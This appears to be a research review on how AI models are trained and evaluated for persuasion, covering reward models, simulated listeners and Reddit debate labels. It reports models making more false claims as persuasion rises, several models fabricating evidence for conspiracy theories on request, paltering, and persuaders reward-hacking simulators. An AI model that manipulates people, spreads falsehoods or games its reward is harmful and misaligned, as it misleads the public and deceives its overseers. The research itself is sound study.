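There are other reasons for caution. The researchers didn't preregister the study, and GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, even though GPT-4 had instructions to persuade and information about each reader. This is odd, because a single message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 6 percentage points in the *Levers* experiments. Fine-tuning also worked in this study but not in *Levers*, perhaps because the models had different starting points. The Llama models in *Levers* had already had ordinary chat training, while a model that has just been trained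 to imitate conspiracy websites can improve a lot just by learning to write a proper argument. The small models in the 2024 experiment could have improved in the same way.

### More claims, fewer true ones

The more persuasive models in the *Levers* experiments tended to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation (its claim density), and these counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more attitude change. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

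But making more claims doesn't always persuade more. In the third experiment, a strategy that stressed how many other people agreed produced about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic instruction, yet it was 0.9 pp less persuasive. Claim density also explains little of the reward model's gain. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.30 pp each accounts for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. The reward model apparently learned to recognise something else that persuades people, which the paper doesn't identify.

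The extra claims were often false. A version of GPT-4o with web search judged 81% of all claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose:

- Selection lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 pp.
- The instruction to use facts and evidence lowered it from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.
- That version's share was 12.5 pp lower than the August 2024 version's.

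Fine-tuning made the Llama models 4.9 percentage points more accurate, though not reliably more persuasive. One reason for the gain in accuracy may be that about three quarters of the conversations eligible for imitation came from the August version of GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the best model, prompt, training and personal information. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. The average effect in these was 15.9 percentage points, or 26.1 points among people who started out opposed. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

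The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims rather than a cause of the persuasion, but the evidence for this is weak. Telling Llama 405B to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive (−0.73 pp, p = .16), but it also raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 pp. At about nine claims per conversation, that is roughly one extra false claim in every four conversations, which could hardly have had a visible effect.

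Comparing all the experimental conditions is more informative. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with a higher share of inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in some of the data they were less persuasive. This makes it more likely that the false claims are a by-product of producing many claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones it can reliably generate. A reward based on attitude ratings still wouldn't penalise the false claims.

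### Would the reward favour true beliefs?

Most political policies have real arguments on both sides, so these experiments can't show whether it is harder to persuade people of something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

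The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The standard version promoted conspiracies just as readily, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The difference in size between the promoting and debunking effects was not statistically significant for either version. The experiments had no control group, but regression to the mean can't explain shifts in opposite directions from the same starting point. A reward based on average belief change would therefore have been about as large for spreading a false theory as for correcting it.

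Debunking did produce more large shifts than promotion. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. A second conversation that corrected the model's false claims brought belief below its original level.

The researchers then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still worked about as well, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but promotion raised it by only 4.6. Promotion weakened partly because in 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. In those conversations it often argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. When the model did try to promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before.

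In the two experiments without the truth instruction, the most accurate quarter of promoting conversations still raised belief by about 11 points, close to the overall average, so lies may not explain the missing third. Costello and colleagues point to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Even if a developer penalized every false claim, a model could still earn a high reward by paltering.

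Newer models differed greatly in how often they promoted conspiracy theories. In the fourth experiment, the prompt explicitly allowed invented evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. Between 41% and 89% of their claims in favour of the theories were false. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and more often argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Its developer's general training had an effect similar to that of the truth constraint, without any special instruction from the researchers.

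Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 pp, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22.2 pp. Promotion had much less effect. Even Claude and Grok, which moved private beliefs by over 20 points, increased willingness to share supportive posts by less than 9 pp, and neither increase was statistically significant. Participants only stated their intentions, but the results suggest that a reward based on what people would post publicly would favour the truth more than one based on what they privately believe.

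## Do a listener's replies give the model feedback during the conversation?

A persuadee's replies give the model feedback throughout the conversation, whereas survey ratings arrive at the end. The model can use each reply immediately because its next message depends on the whole conversation so far. This adaptation doesn't change the model's weights, so what the model learns about one persuadee doesn't carry over to the next conversation. A developer can also store the conversation and train the model on it later, which changes the weights and affects how the model talks to everyone.

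### What an objection shows

Suppose a model is trying to persuade Maria, who drives to work, to support a congestion charge. It argues that the charge will shorten journeys, clean the air and pay for more buses. Maria agrees that the air is bad, but says the first bus from her village leaves after her shift begins. She has accepted the argument about air, rejected the one about buses and ignored the one about journey times. A final rating of 45 out of 100 would not show how she responded to each argument. After her reply, the model can drop the argument about buses and suggest exempting people who drive in before seven.

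A listener's replies can mislead the model about whether it has persuaded her. If Maria writes back, "Fair enough, I hadn't thought of that," she may have changed her mind, but she may also be polite, or keen to finish a paid study. A reply of only "ok" would give the model even less information. Objections can mislead too. Maria may talk about buses when her real concern is the money, and a person who argues hard may be taking the case more seriously than one who agrees with everything.

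### One rating for seven turns

Conversations in the *Levers* experiments averaged seven turns, and each conversation produced one rating, at the end. If Maria's final rating is six points above her predicted rating, the trainer can't tell whether the exemption, the remarks about air or luck caused the difference. Dividing the result among the turns is called credit assignment.

The crudest solution is to give every turn the conversation's whole score. This can work with enough conversations, because good replies will appear more often in successful ones. But each reply's score then includes noise from the other six turns and from the persuadee.

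A better solution is to predict the final rating again after every message. Let h be the conversation so far, m the model's next message and r the persuadee's reply, and let V be the expected final rating given whatever is in the brackets. Then

$$V(h,m,r) - V(h) = \underbrace{V(h,m) - V(h)}_{\text{credit for the message}} + \underbrace{V(h,m,r) - V(h,m)}_{\text{news from the reply}}$$

A message's credit is how much it improves on what the model would usually send at that point. If the predictions are accurate, the news from the reply averages zero, because the predictions already account for how people tend to react.

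The prediction for Maria might start at 40, rise to 42 after the opening arguments, fall to 38 when she mentions the bus, rise to 44 when the model offers an exemption, and reach 47 when she writes "fair enough". The opening message earns 2 points and the exemption earns 6. Her objection lowers the prediction by 4 points, but the model shouldn't lose credit for that if such objections are no more common than predicted. If they are more common, the trainer should lower the prediction for the bus argument. The trainer can make this correction as soon as the reply arrives, before any final rating. Reinforcement learning researchers call this temporal-difference learning.

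The reward model in the *Levers* experiments predicted values of the form V(h, m). All the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same conversation, so differences between persuadees didn't affect the choice between replies. With a good enough predictor, a developer could also score stored conversations that have no final rating.

Turn-by-turn predictions also give a model new errors to exploit. People who write "fair enough" probably give higher final ratings on average, so a persuading model might learn to draw out such replies by ending every message with a question that is awkward to answer with "no". It would get more polite agreement without changing opinions.

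### Conversation against a single message

If adapting to replies helps a model persuade, a conversation should persuade more than a fixed message. In two of the *Levers* experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 pp (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.60 pp (52%) with GPT-4.5. *Levers* describes this result as conclusive, and the advantage is hard to doubt. Its cause is less clear, because the conversations also took much longer than reading 200 words and had room for more claims.

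The same experiments tested whether models persuade better when they know something about the person in advance. Some models received the person's first rating and their written explanation of it. Others were fine-tuned on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political details, or used a reward model that took all of it into account. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 percentage point in any experiment.

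That small gain is a poor measure of the value of adaptation, because the models without personal information were also in a conversation and could learn the persuadee's reasons from the replies. Knowing about Maria's bus in advance might save the model one turn.

According to Dolan (2025) in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that GPT-4 with basic personal information could be more persuasive in online debates than human opponents. This seems to support personalisation more strongly than the *Levers* estimate, which compares AI with AI, but an advantage over humans doesn't measure how much the personal information added.

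A single message gives a cleaner test of tailoring, because the model has no replies to learn from. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with GPT-4, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. They compared four approaches:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to information from the start of the survey
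- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model offered no new arguments and drew out the participant's own reasons for changing

The effects all averaged roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and no approach clearly beat the generic message, although the researchers had expected each approach to beat the one before it.

This is only weak evidence against the *Levers* result, because the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 pp or more, and a 41% gain on effects of 2.5 to 4 pp would be 1.0 to 1.6 pp. The experiments also offer a clue about where the *Levers* gain came from. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the main argument each participant received. The summaries were much alike in all four conditions, and when the arguments were similar, the chance to respond to people added little or nothing.

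*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between one-shot and interactive formats (p = .525). It included only eight one-shot conditions and four interactive ones, from different studies, so the result is very weak evidence that the format doesn't matter.

### Answering objections or supplying facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested persuasive conversations by removing one element at a time. Their 2,193 American participants first described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 either discussed the theory with them over several turns or sent a single message tailored to what they had written. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated.

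After adjustment for people's starting beliefs, the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%), so the conversation was about 27% more effective. Both *Levers* experiments found a larger gain, though the interval here is wide enough to include both of those results.

The two comparisons also measure different things. The message in *Levers* was generic, while in *Just the Facts* GPT-5.2 responded to reasons the participant had just given, as it would in the first turn of a conversation. The *Just the Facts* comparison therefore shows what further turns add after the model's first reply. That first reply seems to produce most of the persuasive effect. How much of its effect depends on tailoring is unknown, because no group in that study received a generic message.

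Single messages are convenient for a trainer because each rating applies to one message, so the trainer doesn't have to divide credit among turns. Fewer people also dropped out, with 0.8% of those assigned to the single message leaving before the final rating, compared with 5.1% of those assigned to the conversation.

In their other experiment, Costello and colleagues let GPT-4 reply to participants as usual but stopped it from using evidence. The model still told participants that the theory was false and built as much rapport as in the ordinary conversation, but it mostly relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary conversation, and some of the 3.8 may be regression to the mean. So without facts, a model that could still respond to everything people wrote achieved at most about a third of the usual effect.

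Shorter replies were not detectably less persuasive. When the prompt asked for brevity, GPT-4 wrote about half as many words and made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, and belief fell by 13.8 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so shorter replies may still have been modestly less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues did find a difference in their study of expert persuaders. When they limited an AI to human speed and message length, it had as many turns as before but was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive, while its claims fell from about 37 to 12.

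Together these results suggest that conversations persuade more mainly because they have room for more relevant facts. Answering objections may still matter because it helps the model choose which facts to give. Someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear about the rod that held it out, however many other facts the model offers. But asking about the listener doesn't seem to be AI's main strength. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which human persuaders were better than GPT-4 at asking questions to learn about the participant, while GPT-4 made more arguments and wrote eight sentences to their two.

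None of these experiments compares responsive replies with prewritten ones while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could let one group converse normally, then send each person in a second group the messages the model wrote to someone in the first. Both groups would see the same number of turns, words and claims, but only the first would get answers to what they wrote. If adaptation accounts for half of GPT-4o's 2.94 pp gain, detecting it would take about 1,700 people per group, or roughly £13,400 in pay at the *Levers* rate. The main difficulty is that replayed messages would sometimes answer points the reader never made, which is off-putting in itself. Researchers could reduce this by matching people who gave similar reasons at the start.

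### People argue less with an AI

A model can only adapt to objections that people raise, and people seem to raise fewer with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments from a paper of the same name by Tomaino and Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a person and others an AI, but an LLM wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more persuaded.

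Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as hard-coded, so they saw little point in arguing. Arguing makes people think of new reasons for what they already believe, which makes them harder to persuade. Consistent with this explanation, the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade it, and disappeared when participants received a one-way message that they couldn't answer.

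Tormala and Lu offer a different explanation (Stanford's news service, 2025). They found that people are more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI because they consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. If this fully explained the results, the AI label should have helped the one-way message too. The findings may still be compatible, since a person can be willing to hear an argument without being persuaded by it.

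The effect probably depends on the topic. Boissin and colleagues (2025), cited by Costello and colleagues, found that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In *Just the Facts*, presenting the exchange as a debate, which should encourage people to argue back, didn't detectably make the AI less persuasive either. A person who likes morning exercise can always think of another reason for it, but someone who believes the moon landing was faked may have no reply when told that a rod held out the flag.

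*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that persuadees contradicted or rejected what the persuader told them in 38.9% of conversations with human persuaders, but in only 29.2% of those with LLMs. This isn't a clean test of Tomaino's explanation, because the humans and the LLMs wrote different things, and the human figure comes from one experiment while the LLM figure pools four. Still, in about seven out of ten conversations, the LLM didn't receive the most useful kind of reply, open disagreement that could show which argument had failed.

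A listener's silence is hard to score because people who argue less may be more persuaded. If so, a reward model that counts silence as failure will penalise some of the most persuasive conversations, but if it counts silence as success, the persuading model may learn to bore people until they stop replying. A developer could draw out more objections by telling participants that the AI is open to persuasion, but the model would then learn from people who argue more, and are harder to persuade, than those it would talk to after training.

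## Can simulated listeners replace human ones in training?

A second language model can play the person being persuaded. It reads the argument, replies in character and rates its agreement within seconds, at almost no cost. If its ratings changed as a person's do, persuasion would have fast feedback, much like programming.

A trainer can also reset a simulated persuadee as often as needed, so that it hears each argument for the first time. In experiments with people, differences between persuadees hide most of the differences between arguments. With a simulator, the persuader can try four approaches on an identical listener from the same point in a conversation, and the trainer can reward the attempts that beat the average of the four. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, works this way.

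### Training against a "rational" listener

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics. In this theory, a sender wants a receiver to act in a certain way and can influence them only by choosing what information to reveal. The receiver knows what the sender wants and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

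The standard example is a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose the judge thinks each defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least 50% likely. Without more evidence, the judge never convicts. The prosecutor therefore orders a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the test incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, so an incriminating result makes guilt 50% likely. The judge now convicts all 60, even though the prosecutor reports the results truthfully and the judge reasons correctly.

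Cheng and You's experiment is much looser than the theory. The sender, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, had to defend a controversial claim. The receiver, Llama 3.1 8B, was instructed to reason like a Bayesian and rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The sender's reward was the rise in that rating, and training changed only the sender's weights.

This reward doesn't fit a truly rational receiver well. In the courtroom example, the judge's belief averages 30% after the test, as it did before. If a sender raises support across hundreds of claims, the listener probably trusts it too much, unless the claims are better than the listener first thought. The receiver's instructions encouraged this trust by stating that the sender uses information objectively.

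The table shows the average rise in support after three rounds of conversation. Cheng and You trained the sender with GRPO and with an older method, PPO, always against Llama.

| Simulated listener | Untrained sender | PPO | GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 as sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

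Training nearly doubled the sender's effect on Llama, but the effect was small to begin with. The trained sender came close to Llama 3.3 70B (0.44), a much larger model, but remained far behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.04) and DeepSeek-R1, which were leading models in early 2025. With a single message instead of a conversation, training raised the effect only from −0.01 to 0.03.

Some of the improvement carried over to Mistral and Qwen, so the sender hadn't only learned Llama's quirks. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. The untrained sender had over six times as much effect on Mistral as on Llama. The gap to the leading models also depended on the listener, with the PPO-trained sender achieving 30% of DeepSeek-R1's effect on Llama and 92% on Mistral. These results don't show which of the three listeners is most like a person.

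Results that transfer between models may not transfer to people, because models can share the same mistakes. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to read transcripts and judge whether the receiver's changes of opinion looked reasonable. The readers approved the direction of the change in 77% to 85% of cases, depending on the round. These ratings don't show whether a person in the receiver's place would have changed their opinion in the same way.

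A direct test on people would be affordable. The training gain on Llama, 0.17 points on a six-step scale, equals about 2.8 percentage points. If the gain carried over fully to people, and their ratings were as noisy as in the *Levers* experiments, detecting it would take about 480 people per group, or just under £4,000 in pay.

### A reward after every message

Simulation also makes it easier to work out which message in a conversation helped. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards the persuader for the simulated persuadee's attitude shift after each turn. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng et al. (2026) reward signs of progress, such as an agreement to donate, and penalise a later change of mind.

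Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, measure the persuadee's state without even waiting for it to state an opinion. After each reply, they copy the conversation and put three yes/no questions to the persuadee in the copy: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal. For each question, they subtract the model's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". If B is the average of the three results, the reward for turn t is

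$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

They then discard the copy, so the questions don't affect the conversation. Maria, the driver in the earlier example, would notice if someone questioned her after every message.

Liu and colleagues combined this turn-by-turn reward with one for the final decision and trained a persuader with 4 billion parameters. On 120 new scenarios, on topics such as medical and financial advice, it won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations. The best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward reached 35.8%, and the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. On a smaller set of 60 scenarios, the trained persuader convinced 75% of listeners played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5, although it had been trained only against Qwen3-14B.

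The persuader reached 52.5% after 60 training steps of 64 conversations each, or 3,840 in total. At the *Levers* rate, that many conversations with people would cost only about £15,400. But people's ratings would be far noisier, and no person could supply four fresh attempts and a reading after every message.

The trained persuader opened about 80% of conversations with questions about the persuadee's concerns, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a decision. This approach suits the rules of the simulation, though it also looks like good salesmanship. Each persuadee had a hidden reason for resisting, and its instructions made it permanently resistant to any strategy that the persuader repeated more than twice without progress. Asking questions first is a good way to find the hidden reason. The experiments described earlier suggest that relevant facts matter more with people. Liu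 and colleagues list transfer to people as an open question.

### How well do models predict real changes of mind?

The best evidence for simulation comes from survey experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 experiments with 119,330 participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the accuracy. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for 476 effects.

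The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to the economist Steve Bickley. For training, this matters less than errors that vary between arguments, because doubling every reward doesn't change which argument wins. A correlation across 70 experiments also overstates how well the simulator would work in training. Part of the correlation can come from telling strong types of experiment from weak ones, while a trainer has to rank similar arguments on the same issue. Megastudies, which test many treatments on one outcome, are closer to the trainer's task. In 15 of these, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

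*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found much larger errors. It used three small commercial models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 climate interventions. The models missed the real effects by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for ordinary regression models given the same information about participants. The errors were larger for actions than for beliefs or policy support.

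Their results also undermine the usual test of a simulator, which is whether its answers resemble people's. Across countries, errors in individual answers correlated at only 0.10 with errors in the predicted effects. Showing the models examples from similar respondents made their answers more realistic but their predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. When Li and Ji removed the persuasive content from a message about scientific consensus, one model's predicted effect on action rose by 3.5 points, so training on that signal would have rewarded a persuader more for making no argument.

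An even closer comparison uses arguments that succeeded or failed with a known person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a forum where people invite others to change their views. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models read the replies while playing the poster. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. GPT-5.5 did best, so the poor results aren't only due to old models.

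These findings are compatible with the correlation of 0.85, because predicting one stranger's reaction is much harder than predicting a group average, and a poster's verdict is noisy. More worryingly, the models agreed with each other much more than with people, so averaging over several models won't remove the errors they share.

Simulations of individuals and small groups have similar problems. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that "digital twins", models built to imitate particular people, don't yet reproduce those people's views. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic respondents also exaggerate differences between demographic groups, so a persuader that practises on them could learn to tailor its arguments to stereotypes.

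### Building in human error

One way to improve a simulator is to tell it how people depart from perfect reasoning. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, do this with equations from psychology and economics. In one of them, Grether's model, the receiver's odds that a defendant is guilty become

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

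A perfect Bayesian has α = β = 1. Suppose the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 4, and the evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. The Bayesian ends at even odds, a 50% probability of guilt. Someone who underweights the evidence, with β = 0.5, ends at 33%, and someone who underweights the prior odds, with α = 0.5, ends at 67%.

Large models could follow such rules from a prompt, but small ones could not do so reliably. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained three small models on cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, rewarding them for matching the equation's answer. This reduced their error by an average of 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range. The researchers then trained senders against a mixture of receivers with different biases. These senders changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than senders trained only against Bayesian receivers,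 even when the listener was GPT-5-mini.

The receivers learned to match equations that may not describe people accurately. The only comparison with real decisions used Old Bailey verdicts, where prompts based on Grether's model improved stronger models' match rate by 4.7% to 9.1% over prompts that only described a persona. Each judge's parameters were estimated from that judge's own verdicts, which may explain some of the improvement. No living person took part as a persuadee. The more useful result may be that varying the listeners helps, because a sender that has to persuade many kinds of listener can't rely on the weakness of one.

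### Persuading the simulator instead of the person

Training can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues saw a version of this in their simulation. When they doubled the weight on the turn-by-turn reward, the persuader shifted the persuadee's measured beliefs as much as before, but full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30%. The persuader had learned to make the persuadee feel receptive without getting them to decide.

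Simulated listeners tend to be agreeable, and a model training to persuade real people can exploit this. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a model in training can win the approval of a sycophantic simulator without succeeding at the real task. Simulated customers are also too polite and too talkative, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 15% of people's. A model that trains on such listeners gets little practice with people who say "no" and leave.

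In Chen and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to convince the real poster, so it would have rewarded most of these failed arguments. The models as a group preferred replies that stayed close to the poster's own words, while people were more persuaded by new material. The models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. Training against them might therefore favour a persuader that repeats the listener's points and cites impressive credentials.

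Some simulators understate effects rather than exaggerate them. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that when GPT-4o-mini predicted clicks on news headlines, its answers recovered only 39% of the real differences between versions. A trainer therefore can't correct every simulator by halving its predicted effects.

### Screening with models and checking with people

A poor simulator can still be useful for screening because it can judge so many messages. Suppose its scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with true persuasiveness. If both follow a bell curve, the top scorer among 1,000 messages will be about 0.97 standard deviations more persuasive than the average message. A reward model with a correlation of 0.6 would achieve almost the same by choosing among 12. This assumes that the simulator is as reliable for extreme messages as for ordinary ones, but the highest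 scores are the most likely to result from its mistakes. A developer could deal with this by having people judge the top 16 in an elimination contest like the one described earlier.

Human ratings can also correct the simulator's average error. Let f be the simulator's prediction for a person and y the person's actual rating. With predictions for N people and real ratings from n others, a corrected estimate of a message's effect is

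$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

The second term is the simulator's average error. The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is bad, as long as both groups come from the same population. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when such methods add precision and how to divide a budget between people and predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that treating simulated and real people as interchangeable, by contrast, has no formal statistical guarantees, though it can be good enough for exploration.

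Simulated listeners may save few participants. Even with the best weighting and unlimited free predictions, the share saved is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, the same formula as for adjusting for first ratings. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of participants, and halving the number requires a correlation of 0.71. In a persuasion experiment, the first rating already predicts much of the second, so the simulator has to predict the rest, which digital twins seem to get wrong. Using simulators for screening therefore looks more promising than using them to replace participants in the final comparison.

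There is some evidence for each part of this approach. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. GPT-4 could also help identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that this makes screening useful to someone spreading harmful messages even if the model refuses to write them. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues improved predictions for unseen studies by fine-tuning on 2.9 million human responses. However, they measured how well the predictions matched people's answers, which Li and Ji found to be a poor guide to how accurately a model predicts effects.

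Neither Cheng and You nor Liu and colleagues combined training against a simulator with measuring the result on people and using the errors to repair the simulator. A developer doing so would need to keep collecting human ratings during training, as with a reward model.

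## Do online debate forums supply ready-made labels for persuasion?

Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView publicly report when someone changes their mind, without being paid to do so. They post an opinion with their reasons and invite strangers to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with a delta (Δ), the mathematical symbol for change, and explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a public leaderboard of the users who have earned the most.

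In an example from *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a poster argued that schools should pay more to teachers of subjects where teachers are scarce. One reply objected that an English teacher would resent a better-paid physics teacher, and that pupils would notice which subjects the school valued. The poster thanked the writer for raising factors they had ignored, and gave a delta.

When one reply to a post changes the poster's mind and another doesn't, the two form a labelled pair. Because both replies address the same person and the same opinion, pairing removes much of the variation between persuadees that makes survey ratings noisy.

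### The 2016 dataset

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) introduced the dataset that researchers still use. It contains 20,626 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, with about 1.26 million posts and replies. In the more active discussions, about 30% of posters gave a delta.

For each challenger who won a delta, Tan and colleagues looked for an unsuccessful challenger in the same discussion whose opening reply used the most similar words. If A and B are the sets of words in the two replies, leaving out common words such as "the", their similarity is

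$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two replies each use 60 distinct words and share 20 of them, their similarity is 20/100, or 0.2. The aim was to compare replies that made similar claims and differed mostly in how the challengers expressed those claims.

The researchers left out opening replies of fewer than 50 words. They also required at least ten challengers in the discussion, and at least three failed attempts before the poster's last reply, to make it more likely that the poster had seen enough of the arguments. After this filtering, more than a million replies yielded only 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing.

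A simple statistical model based on the overlap in wording between a reply and the original post picked the winner in 65.1% of the 807 test pairs, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Guessing would give 50%, and choosing the longer reply gave about 60%. A reward model trained on these pairs would probably learn to favour length before anything subtler.

The best predictor of a winning reply was its use of more content words that the poster had not used. Winning replies were also longer, linked to more outside sources and used calmer language. Chen and colleagues likewise found that length and links predicted success, but they used the same forum data, so this isn't independent confirmation. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit’s r/ChangeMyView* compares the all-time top delta earners with equally active users, and the top earners also wrote longer comments and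 cited more outside evidence. These findings fit the experiments in which relevant facts accounted for most of the persuasion, though Tan and colleagues make no causal claims about their predictors.

The forum also shows that people learn little from deltas. Tan and colleagues divided the history of each challenger with at least 16 attempts into four periods, and found that success rates didn't rise from one period to the next. These users may have moved on to harder posts as they improved, but they also had few deltas to learn from. *Can AI Change Your View?* puts the success rate of ordinary replies at 2.7%, and at that rate a user has about a two in three chance of earning no deltas in 16 attempts.

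### How good are the labels?

A developer could train a model on the archive of deltas, or post the model's own replies and wait to see whether they earn deltas. Using the archive is much faster, but its labels apply to text written by people rather than by the model.

| Property | Archived deltas | Deltas for a model's new replies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Each poster decides what counts as a change | The same |
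| Speed | Immediate | The poster has to read and answer |
| Scalability | Thousands of free pairs | Limited by the number of new posts |
| Low noise | One person's verdict, given once | The same |
| Graded reward | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| Validity | A public statement by a willing persuadee | The same |

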